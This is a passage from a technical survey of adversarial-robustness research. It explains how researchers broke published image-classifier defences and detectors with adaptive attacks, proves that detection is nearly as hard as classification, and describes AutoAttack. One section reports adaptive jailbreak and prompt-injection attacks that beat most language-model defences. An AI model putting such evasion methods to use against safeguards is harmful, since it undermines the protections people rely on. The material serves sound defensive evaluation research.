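Tramèr and colleagues describe how they developed each attack, including failed attempts. They began by reading the paper and the code for clues to what the defence depended on. One defence, a generative classifier, used three networks and scored each class by adding four terms. They compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, before they had addressed the defence's extra detection step.

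The attacker next needs an objective that is highest when the attack has succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective consistent, and the requirement is easy to miss. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, another of the 13 defences, trains one detector per class. One version gives an image the label of the detector with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3. Adding 4 to both scores raises the designers' objective from 3 to 7, but the label stays the same because the right class still scores higher.

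Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, raised its score relative to the others until it was the highest, and only then raised its absolute score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

They also recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because each added component can introduce a mistake and a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. Finally, the attacker has to check that the search has found about the best result it can. The table shows how much this matters for Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to give different predictions. Its designers tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

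| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack | 0% |

None of these changes is specific to Ensemble Diversity. Tramèr and colleagues had studied how it was trained, found nothing likely to mask gradients, and guessed that a properly run standard attack would be enough to break it.

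### One objective for a classifier and a detector

Against a detector, the attacker needs an input that the victim model misclassifies and the detector doesn't flag. Carlini and Wagner turn this into a single classification problem. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ be the victim's raw scores for its $N$ classes, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. They add an extra class for flagged inputs:

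$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_i(x) & \text{if } i\le N\\[2pt] (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x) & \text{if } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Assuming the highest ordinary score is positive, $G$ gives the extra class the top score if the detector flags the input, and otherwise returns the victim's usual label. The attacker runs the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ towards a wrong label, so any input that succeeds is both misclassified and unflagged.

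Suppose an altered image of a 3 scores 8 for the label "3" and 6 for the label "8", with $D=0.5$. The extra class scores $1.5\times8=12$, so the image counts as flagged. If the attack later reaches 9 for "8", 7 for "3" and $D=-0.2$, the extra class scores $0.8\times9=7.2$, so the label "8" has the highest score and the attack has succeeded.

When any one of several detectors can reject an input, He and colleagues use the highest detector score as $D(x)$. The same construction would fit DeepFense's latent defenders when one flag is enough to raise the alarm. Each defender's score would be the distance from the target class's centre minus the threshold. The centre stays fixed during the search because the attacker chooses the target label in advance.

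A more obvious approach is to add a classification loss and a detection loss, with a weight $\lambda$ to balance them. This can easily go wrong. Let $m$ be the wrong class's lead over the right one, so the victim is fooled when $m$ is above 0. Suppose the detector flags inputs for which $(m+1)^2$ is above 4, which here means $m$ above 1. Every $m$ between 0 and 1 is then a successful attack. An attacker who minimises

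$$-m+\lambda(m+1)^2$$

ends up at $m=\frac{1}{2\lambda}-1$. With $\lambda=0.1$, that is $m=4$, and the detector flags the input. With $\lambda=1$, it is $m=-0.5$, and the victim still gives the right label. Only weights between 0.25 and 0.5 work, although successful inputs exist whatever the weight. The problem is that each term still affects the result after its condition has been met. If the attacker instead minimises $\max(0,-m)+\lambda\max(0,(m+1)^2-4)$, every $m$ from 0 to 1 gives the minimum of zero, for any positive $\lambda$.

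Differences in scale can also weaken an attack, as Carlini and Wagner found with a detector that used dropout, which switches off neurons at random. The detector flagged inputs whose predictions varied too much from run to run. Carlini and Wagner built $G$ as before, but the detector still flagged 60% of their attacks. Its score came from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, while the classifier's raw scores change much less, so no single constant in the attack could balance the two.

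Carlini and Wagner dropped $G$, sampled many fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and averaged the usual attack loss over them. If every version gives the same wrong label, the predictions hardly vary and the detector does not flag the input. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector caught most adaptive attacks, at a rate not far from the 66% that DeepFense stopped at its looser setting.

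### The 2017 detectors and cleaners

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They first ran their own L2 attack without accounting for the detectors, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. For instance, a detector network attached to a hidden layer caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with 28% false positives. They then adapted their attacks to the detectors and defeated all ten. The table gives the average L2 change needed to defeat five of them.

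| Detector | Dataset | Undefended | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the victim | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network looking at the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network looking at a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

Dropout did best overall of the ten defences. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change an image about five times as much to get past it, although people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner write that dropout was the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken.

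The kernel density detector is the defence most similar to DeepFense. It compares an image's features in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags images that lie in sparse regions. It worked on MNIST against an attacker unaware of it. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against that attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their new class than the original images did of theirs. This is evidence against the stronger version of DeepFense's hypothesis, that well-covered regions contain few adversarial inputs, but it isn't decisive, because DeepFense trains its defenders to pack each class tightly and this detector used features without that training.

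Another detector looked for digits that had unusual values along the last principal components, the directions in which the images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always black in real digits but which ordinary attacks brightened slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect.

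A weakness of these results is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from the papers, because the code hadn't been released. They found the hidden-layer network very difficult to train, and its designers may have had a better version.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the three defences that Rouhani and colleagues later compared with DeepFense in a short follow-up paper, *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks” are Not Robust*. MagNet uses autoencoders to reject images far from the training data and to clean the rest. Its designers claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the defence but not its parameters, and relied partly on choosing an autoencoder at random from a pool.

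Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet under those conditions. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for changes that worked against all of them. They weighted the classification and detection losses separately, and made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's so that the attack would transfer to MagNet. It succeeded on 99% of MNIST images, with changes 1.37 times as large as those needed without a defence, and on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, with changes 1.5 times as large.

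The other two defences were simpler. "Efficient Defenses" trains the network on noisy images and limits its activations to a fixed range. APE-GAN cleans images with a generative network. Carlini and Wagner applied their standard attack to each complete defended system and succeeded every time. On MNIST, the changes to the images were 26% larger for "Efficient Defenses" and 6% larger for APE-GAN than for an undefended network. These attacks had full access to the defence, so the "gray-box" label in Rouhani and colleagues' magazine article fits only the attack on MagNet.

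### Whether redundancy helps

DeepFense is based on the idea that an attack that gets past one defender will probably fail against the next. If three defenders each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all of them. But an adaptive attacker can search for a change to the input that all three miss. He et al. tested how much harder combining defences makes this search, using about 100 images per experiment.

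Warren He and colleagues first attacked Feature Squeezing, which compares the network's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer grey or colour levels, and a smoothed copy. It treats a large disagreement as a sign of attack. The defence uses both simplifications because reducing the levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The researchers fooled every version of the defence on every image they tried. The table gives the average size of their changes to the images, measured by L2 distance.

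| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required changes 23% larger than its stronger part did. On CIFAR-10, the combination oddly appears weaker than one of its parts. An image that gets past the combined detector has to produce similar predictions with and without the reduced colour levels, so it will normally fool the reduced version too. The attack on reduced colours alone therefore probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. He et al. ran that attack without the rounding step and checked afterwards which images happened to still fool the model after rounding. So even their figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

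Next, He et al. attacked an ensemble of specialists, in which one network classifies all ten digits and 20 others each handle a subset. To succeed, an attack must get the chosen wrong label from every network that can output it. Their attack succeeded on every image, but it needed changes 81% larger than an attack on a single network.

They also joined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged. Fooling all three took an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network. He and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer easily between the detectors, and they measured how often:

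| Attack built against | Fools image detector | Fools hidden-layer detector | Fools kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer between detectors explains less of the ensemble's weakness than He and colleagues suggest. Kernel density barely worked on CIFAR-10, so it isn't surprising that most attacks fooled it. Only about half of the attacks transferred between the two detectors that did work. The ensemble was weak mainly because the attacker could target all three detectors at once, which doesn't require transfer. The same goes for DeepFense's chain of defenders.

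Redundancy did force the attacker to make larger changes in all three experiments, as it did in DeepFense's own test, but the increases were much smaller than multiplying the detectors' miss rates would suggest. The experiments by He and colleagues covered only three combinations. The designers of two had chosen components to make up for one another's weaknesses, but DeepFense also trains one component on changes aimed at another, which none of the three did.

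Later designers kept working on ensembles. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, including *Ensemble Diversity* and two other ensembles. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. The paper observes that different alterations work against different attacks, and argues that weak defences can complement one another if they are numerous and varied enough. This is useful against a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker would target the vote itself.

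### When designers run their own adaptive tests

These failures led more designers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether those tests could be trusted, the team chose 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, to cover a range of ideas. Most of the papers included an explicit adaptive test, but at least three did not.

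All 13 fell well short of their claims. The table gives five results on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | How it works | Original accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each learn a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners Take All, adversarially trained | Each layer keeps only its largest values | 50% | 0.16% |
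| Mixup Inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, with a separate classifier | One detector per class checks the label | 30% | 11% |

Some of these figures overstate how much the defences helped. Mixup Inference's network had 42.5% robust accuracy without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net and k-Winners Take All were less robust than ordinary adversarial training, probably because their designers, like those of thermometer encoding, trained them against weak attacks.

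A weak adaptive test can mislead readers as much as a missing one. Readers can discount a claim when they see that a test is missing, but they may take a table labelled "adaptive attack" as a sign that someone has already looked for the weak points. The adaptive test in the Mixup Inference paper averaged several adversarial inputs generated with a poor attack, but averaging failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole defence, including the blending step.

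Another defence flags images whose predictions change too much under random noise, and images that take too many steps to turn into adversarial ones. These checks are meant to catch adversarial images that sit too near a decision boundary or too far from one. The designers' adaptive attack summed four loss terms, three of them unweighted. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimise all four, so they instead made an adversarial image that the network was very confident about, then moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the adversarial images.

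One of the 13 defences detects adversarial audio by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and checking that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost the attack Tramèr and colleagues would have used, except that it applied a single weight to two of the loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this weight was the problem, but when they tried the attack with the single weight, it worked every time. The designers hadn't released their attack code, so nobody outside could find the actual mistake.

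Readers could have spotted some of these weak tests from the published results. Both special attacks by ME-Net's designers did clearly worse than PGD with BPDA, a warning sign that also appeared in the tests of Ptolemy and DNNShield.

Testers can't rely on copying an attack that worked against another defence. Tramèr and colleagues beat The Odds are Odd, which checks how predictions respond to noise, by making an image's raw scores match those of a real image from another class. Combined with averaging over the noise, this cut the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to 0%. Gan and colleagues used the same basic idea against Ptolemy with much less success. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

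### Sabre

Sabre cleans each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

Carlini noticed that some of the results reported for Sabre were impossible. The defence supposedly kept about 93% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. On a speech dataset, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. He found the cause in the code, and the designers then released three revised versions. He broke each one by changing one line or one setting.

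| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA around a cleaning step that already had useful gradients | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounding with a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding with a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding while building the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10, down from an apparent 90% |
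| Fourth | Gradients that pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The rounding function in the second version resembles the staircase in the gradient-masking example, except that each stair slopes slightly downwards while the staircase as a whole goes up. Its designers wanted rounding to have a usable gradient, but their formula subtracted a small multiple of the input from the rounded value. PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny slope sends it in the wrong direction.

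The 79% accuracy on MNIST comes more from the data than from Sabre. This version rounded every pixel to pure black or pure white, and most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. A perturbation budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the halfway point, so rounding turns it back to black. Earlier work had reported 87% accuracy with rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have lowered accuracy.

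The designers told Carlini that they had meant Sabre to withstand only the attacks in their paper, not future ones. Most readers would have taken a much broader claim from the paper.

### The same pattern in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Designers have mostly tested defences against both with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks given little computing time.

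In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 such defences, ranging from added instructions to extra training. They largely followed each defence's original test procedure but replaced the attacks with adaptive ones, some automated and some from a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting scoring errors.

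Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero. Against two defences that rely on added instructions, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. They also gave the attacker a great deal of computing power, so the results show that the defences can be beaten but not how much computing power an attacker needs.

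### Whether the record is biased

Researchers who re-evaluate defences choose which ones to attack, and failed attacks are hard to publish because reviewers can't easily tell whether the defence was good or the attack was bad. The published results could therefore make defences as a group look weaker than they are.

How serious this selection bias is depends on the study. Sabre is the clearest case of a selected target, since its published numbers already looked wrong. Carlini and Wagner did little selecting when they chose their ten detectors, which came from the earliest papers on detection. Athalye and colleagues likewise covered every ICLR 2018 defence that met their criteria, and reported that two of the nine held up.

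Tramèr and colleagues fall in between. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas rather than a random sample, but they say they published results for every defence they initially selected. They had expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to withstand their attacks, and they report that it and ME-Net kept some robustness. The sample may even have been stronger than average, since it came from leading conferences, whose reviewers had already rejected other defences.

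Even a random sample of 13 would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a fifth of all comparable defences were sound, the chance of drawing 13 unsound ones would be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%. So breaking all 13 doesn't rule out a sizeable minority of sound defences. The 13 defences also share ideas, which makes the effective sample smaller.

The re-evaluations described in this section aren't independent of one another, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of all of them. This may mean that a small group is unusually good at breaking defences, in which case the results are weaker evidence of what a typical attacker could do. It could also mean that the targets were all chosen in similar ways.

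This bias casts little doubt on the individual breaks, because other people can check a successful attack by running the altered image through the defence and measuring the change. The designers of 12 of the 13 defences in the 2020 study confirmed the results. The bias does affect the estimate of how many defences would fail. To improve that estimate, re-evaluators would need to name their targets in advance and publish the attacks that don't work.

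## Whether detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them

DeepFense and other detectors rely on the idea that refusing a doubtful input is easier than labelling it correctly. Given an altered image of a 3, a classifier has to identify the original digit, while a detector only has to flag the image as altered. Detection can be easier at the same perturbation budget. For example, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit solid grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget on more than one kind of digit, but a detector can refuse all grey images.

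Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, but that doesn't show that other detectors would fail. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a more general result, that a detector robust at a budget of $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

### From a detector to a classifier

The proof needs a strict definition of robustness. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at a budget $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

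- It accepts the unaltered image and gives it the right label.
- For every altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the right label or rejects the input.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The second covers every change within the budget, including those that no known attack would find.

Suppose an attacker sends $\hat x$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for a point $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for $x'$.

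This search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The classifier may come across a different accepted point first, but the label will still be right. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

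For example, suppose images are single numbers, an image of a 3 is at 0.30, and the detector is robust there at $\varepsilon=0.10$. Between 0.20 and 0.40, it either answers "3" or rejects. If the attacker moves the input to 0.35 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 0.30 to 0.40 and can find only points labelled 3. If the attacker moves it to 0.38, the search runs from 0.33 to 0.43 and might find an accepted point labelled 8 at 0.42, so the budget has to be halved.

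Error-correcting codes work in much the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. To fool it, an attacker would need an input for which the classifier gives every point within $\varepsilon/2$ the same wrong label. But if the input is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, and the classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the input. A halfway point always exists for L2 and L-infinity, but not always for L0, which counts changed pixels, because an odd number of changes can't be split evenly.

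The resulting detector also rejects many clean images. If the classifier has 90% accuracy on clean images and 60% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$, the detector gives the right label to only 60% of clean images. With unlimited computation, the option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget a defence can withstand.

### The cost of the search

The new classifier would need far too much computation to run as described. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so trying just two values for each would mean checking about $10^{925}$ images. A gradient search would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted points, just as an attack can miss adversarial inputs.

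People already classify slightly altered images correctly, so a robust classifier can exist, but it would be surprising to get one, even an unusable one, from a trained detector without any more training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is in doing the same on new images. If he is right, a long search at test time shouldn't produce a huge gain in robustness, and a detector that implies one is probably weaker than its designers think.

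This last step is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether unlimited computation would make robust classifiers easier to build.

### Applying the argument to published detectors

To compare a detector with classifiers, Tramèr estimates its robust accuracy with detection, which is the share of images on which it meets both conditions. This is at least

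$$1-(\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}+\text{clean error}),$$

where the false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses and the clean error is the share of unaltered images that the victim model mislabels. The estimate is cautious because the same image can count towards more than one kind of error.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for instance, had a 20% false positive rate, missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 4, and used a classifier with 5% clean error. Such a detector would imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. That would be an enormous advance, since the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that budget.

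He did this for 14 detectors and found that 12 implied better classifiers than any then known. The table shows five of the 14, all of which outside researchers attacked in work described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of distances to nearest neighbours | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
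| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Last principal components | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes the implied robustness in all 12 cases as far beyond the state of the art. This slightly overstates the gap, which is more than ten percentage points in nine cases but only two to seven in the other three. A plausible claim can also be false. The figure for The Odds are Odd was below the limit, but an adaptive attack reduced the defence's detection rate to zero.

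The designers may not have made these claims at all. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. For these detectors, the comparison mainly shows how misleading it would be to treat results against fixed attacks as evidence of robustness.

Applying the argument to a new detector requires a stated budget and distance, the victim model's clean error, and the false positive and false negative rates at a single threshold. The false negative rate has to come from the strongest attack available at that budget. Tramèr left out detectors for which only an AUC was reported, because he saw no way to get a useful bound from it. An AUC does give a loose bound, since at the best threshold the two error rates add up to at most $\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$. An AUC of 0.95 therefore allows a total anywhere from 5% to about 32%, which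 is usually too wide a range to help much, but the bound becomes tight when the AUC is close to 1.

### Why DeepFense's figures don't fit

The adaptive test by Rouhani and colleagues has a false positive rate but no perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. With 16 defenders at the stricter threshold setting (SP 5%), DeepFense wrongly flagged 27.6% of legitimate digits and missed 16% of attacks. The formula gives about 56%, before subtracting the victim model's own errors. If the attack really had no limit, this figure would imply a classifier that stays right on more than half of all digits however much the attacker changes them, which is impossible with ten classes.

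The average distortion doesn't show how many attacks succeed within a given budget. Suppose two successful attacks need changes of size 1 and 3, while two others both need changes of size 2. Both pairs average 2, but at a budget of 1.5 one attack in the first pair succeeds and neither in the second does. Rouhani and colleagues could have avoided the problem by publishing the size of every successful change, so that readers could count how many fell within any budget.

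The argument does apply to DeepFense's idea of rejecting inputs that lie away from the training data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) extends the reduction to this kind of detection. Anyone who can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs despite small changes, and has labels for the familiar ones, can also classify robustly. DeepFense's training data is labelled, so a robust version of its detector would also have been a breakthrough in classification.

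### A layer-inconsistency detector from 2025

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a more recent detector that also looks at hidden layers. They suggest that the effect of an attack usually grows abruptly at a few layers instead of steadily through the network. When they compared original images with altered versions, the effect of the alteration grew beyond the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images but only 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as cropping.

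Their detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, so it uses two indirect checks. In the first, small networks trained on legitimate images reconstruct earlier layers' features from the last layer's, and large errors at a few layers count as suspicious. In the second, the detector transforms the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes too much relative to the features. It then combines the two scores.

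The detector did extremely well against attackers who didn't know about it. On ImageNet, its AUC was 0.9999 for PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. By the bound above, the two error rates total at most 1.4%. The victim network, DenseNet-121, labels about three-quarters of clean ImageNet images correctly. If the AUC held for every attack, the reduction would give a classifier with roughly 73% robust accuracy at 2.5/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 55% at 1/255. This gap was a good reason to expect that an adaptive attack would do much better than PGD.

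Yun and colleagues ran such attacks on CIFAR-10. In the table, "robust accuracy" is the defence's success rate on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The defence succeeds if the classifier still labels the image correctly or the detector flags it. The detector's threshold gives a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, 1,000 queries to the classifier | 8/255 | 97.6% |
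| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 | 75.4% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% |
| PGD through the classifier and detector | 8/255 | 20.7–23.4% |
| The same PGD, with an adversarially trained classifier | 8/255 | 93.3–93.6% |

Orthogonal-PGD is an attack on detectors, designed so that progress against the classifier doesn't undo progress against the detector. Yun and colleagues include SimBA, which uses no gradients, to check for gradient masking. But SimBA uses only the classifier's outputs and isn't designed to evade the detector, so the 97.6% result is weak evidence about whether the detector's gradients are misleading. A query attack that also uses the detector's score would be a better check.

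These figures don't count false alarms, which must be subtracted before comparing them with classifiers' accuracy. If the ordinary classifier labels 94% of clean images correctly, subtracting the 5% false positive rate turns 20.7% into $0.94\times0.207-0.05$, or about 14%. The reduction then implies a classifier with about 14% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%, so the claim is entirely believable, but the detector gives little protection on its own. Raising the false positive rate to 50% lifts the Orthogonal-PGD figure at 8/255 to 80.8%, but the same calculation gives only about 26%.

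If the adversarially trained classifier labels 85% to 90% of clean images correctly, the adjusted figure is between 74% and 79%. This is about what Tramèr's reverse construction would achieve with the 79% classifier, but without the impossible search that construction requires. The reduction allows this result, but it would be impressive for a network with only 1.7 million parameters.

The attack may also have been too weak. It adds a weighted detection term to the classification loss, which can fail when fooling the classifier conflicts with evading detection. On PGD inputs that fooled the ordinary classifier, Yun and colleagues found that the directions for fooling the classifier and passing the reconstruction check were opposed 99.8% of the time. They tried only three weights and say that stronger attacks still need testing.

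Most of the improvement came from changing the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found a similar effect with a different detector, which worked better after the underlying network was adversarially trained. This fits the view that detection and classification are closely linked.

### What the reduction leaves open

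Doubling the attack budget can lower robust accuracy considerably. Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 79% for a budget of 4/255, while *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites 66.6% for 8/255. An efficient detector that matched the 4/255 figure at 8/255 could therefore gain about 12 percentage points, so Tramèr's conclusion that a detection option gives little or no help seems too pessimistic. Certified detectors already come close to matching certified classifiers at twice the budget. Tramèr cites a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and an efficient certified detector with 37% at 8/255.

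Palumbo and colleagues also study a setting that the theorem doesn't cover, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test inputs before settling on a model. They report 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 and present it as a significant improvement on the 66.6% for classifiers that can't reject inputs. Compared with the 79% at half the budget, their result doesn't look like an advance, although the difference in settings makes both comparisons rough.

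The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to some realistic attacks, such as placing a sticker over one small square of an image. Two such changes in opposite corners don't add up to one slightly larger square, so the step from $\varepsilon/2$ to $\varepsilon$ fails.

The most serious objection to the reduction is that it ignores limits on the attacker's computation, which a detector may depend on. Suppose a camera signs every photograph with a secret key, and the receiver rejects any photograph with an invalid signature. The receiver can detect tampering easily but can't restore the original. An unlimited search would find valid signatures for altered photographs, so this detector isn't robust in Tramèr's sense. It is still secure in practice because no real attacker can carry out that search. DeepFense and the layer-inconsistency detector have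 no comparable secret in a white-box test, where the attacker can compute every score they use and follow its gradient.

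## Standard attacks and public benchmarks

Most of the inflated claims described so far came from tests that the defence's designers had chosen and tuned. Ensemble Diversity's robust accuracy of 48%, for example, fell to 0% when other researchers ran ordinary attacks with better settings. If everyone ran the same strong attack with the same settings, readers could compare defences directly, and the test would catch many careless evaluations. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has been the usual choice for image classifiers since 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare defences.

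### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give three reasons why tests with PGD go wrong. PGD moves by the same distance at every step, the gradient of its usual loss can vanish, and many testers use no other attack. Croce and Hein wanted a test that doesn't need tuning for each new defence.

Their replacement for PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range in which a pixel may move, so that it can explore widely. It then checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

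- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found hasn't improved since then.

When APGD halves its step size, it goes back to the best point it has found and continues from there. For example, it halves the step size at step 41 if only 14 of the 19 steps since step 22 (74%) raised the loss.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with very large steps throughout the attack.

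#### A loss that ignores scale

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, rounding can turn the gradient into exact zeros, as happened with the voting classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large number. This scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the network is exactly as robust as before.

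Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being another name for raw scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_w-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

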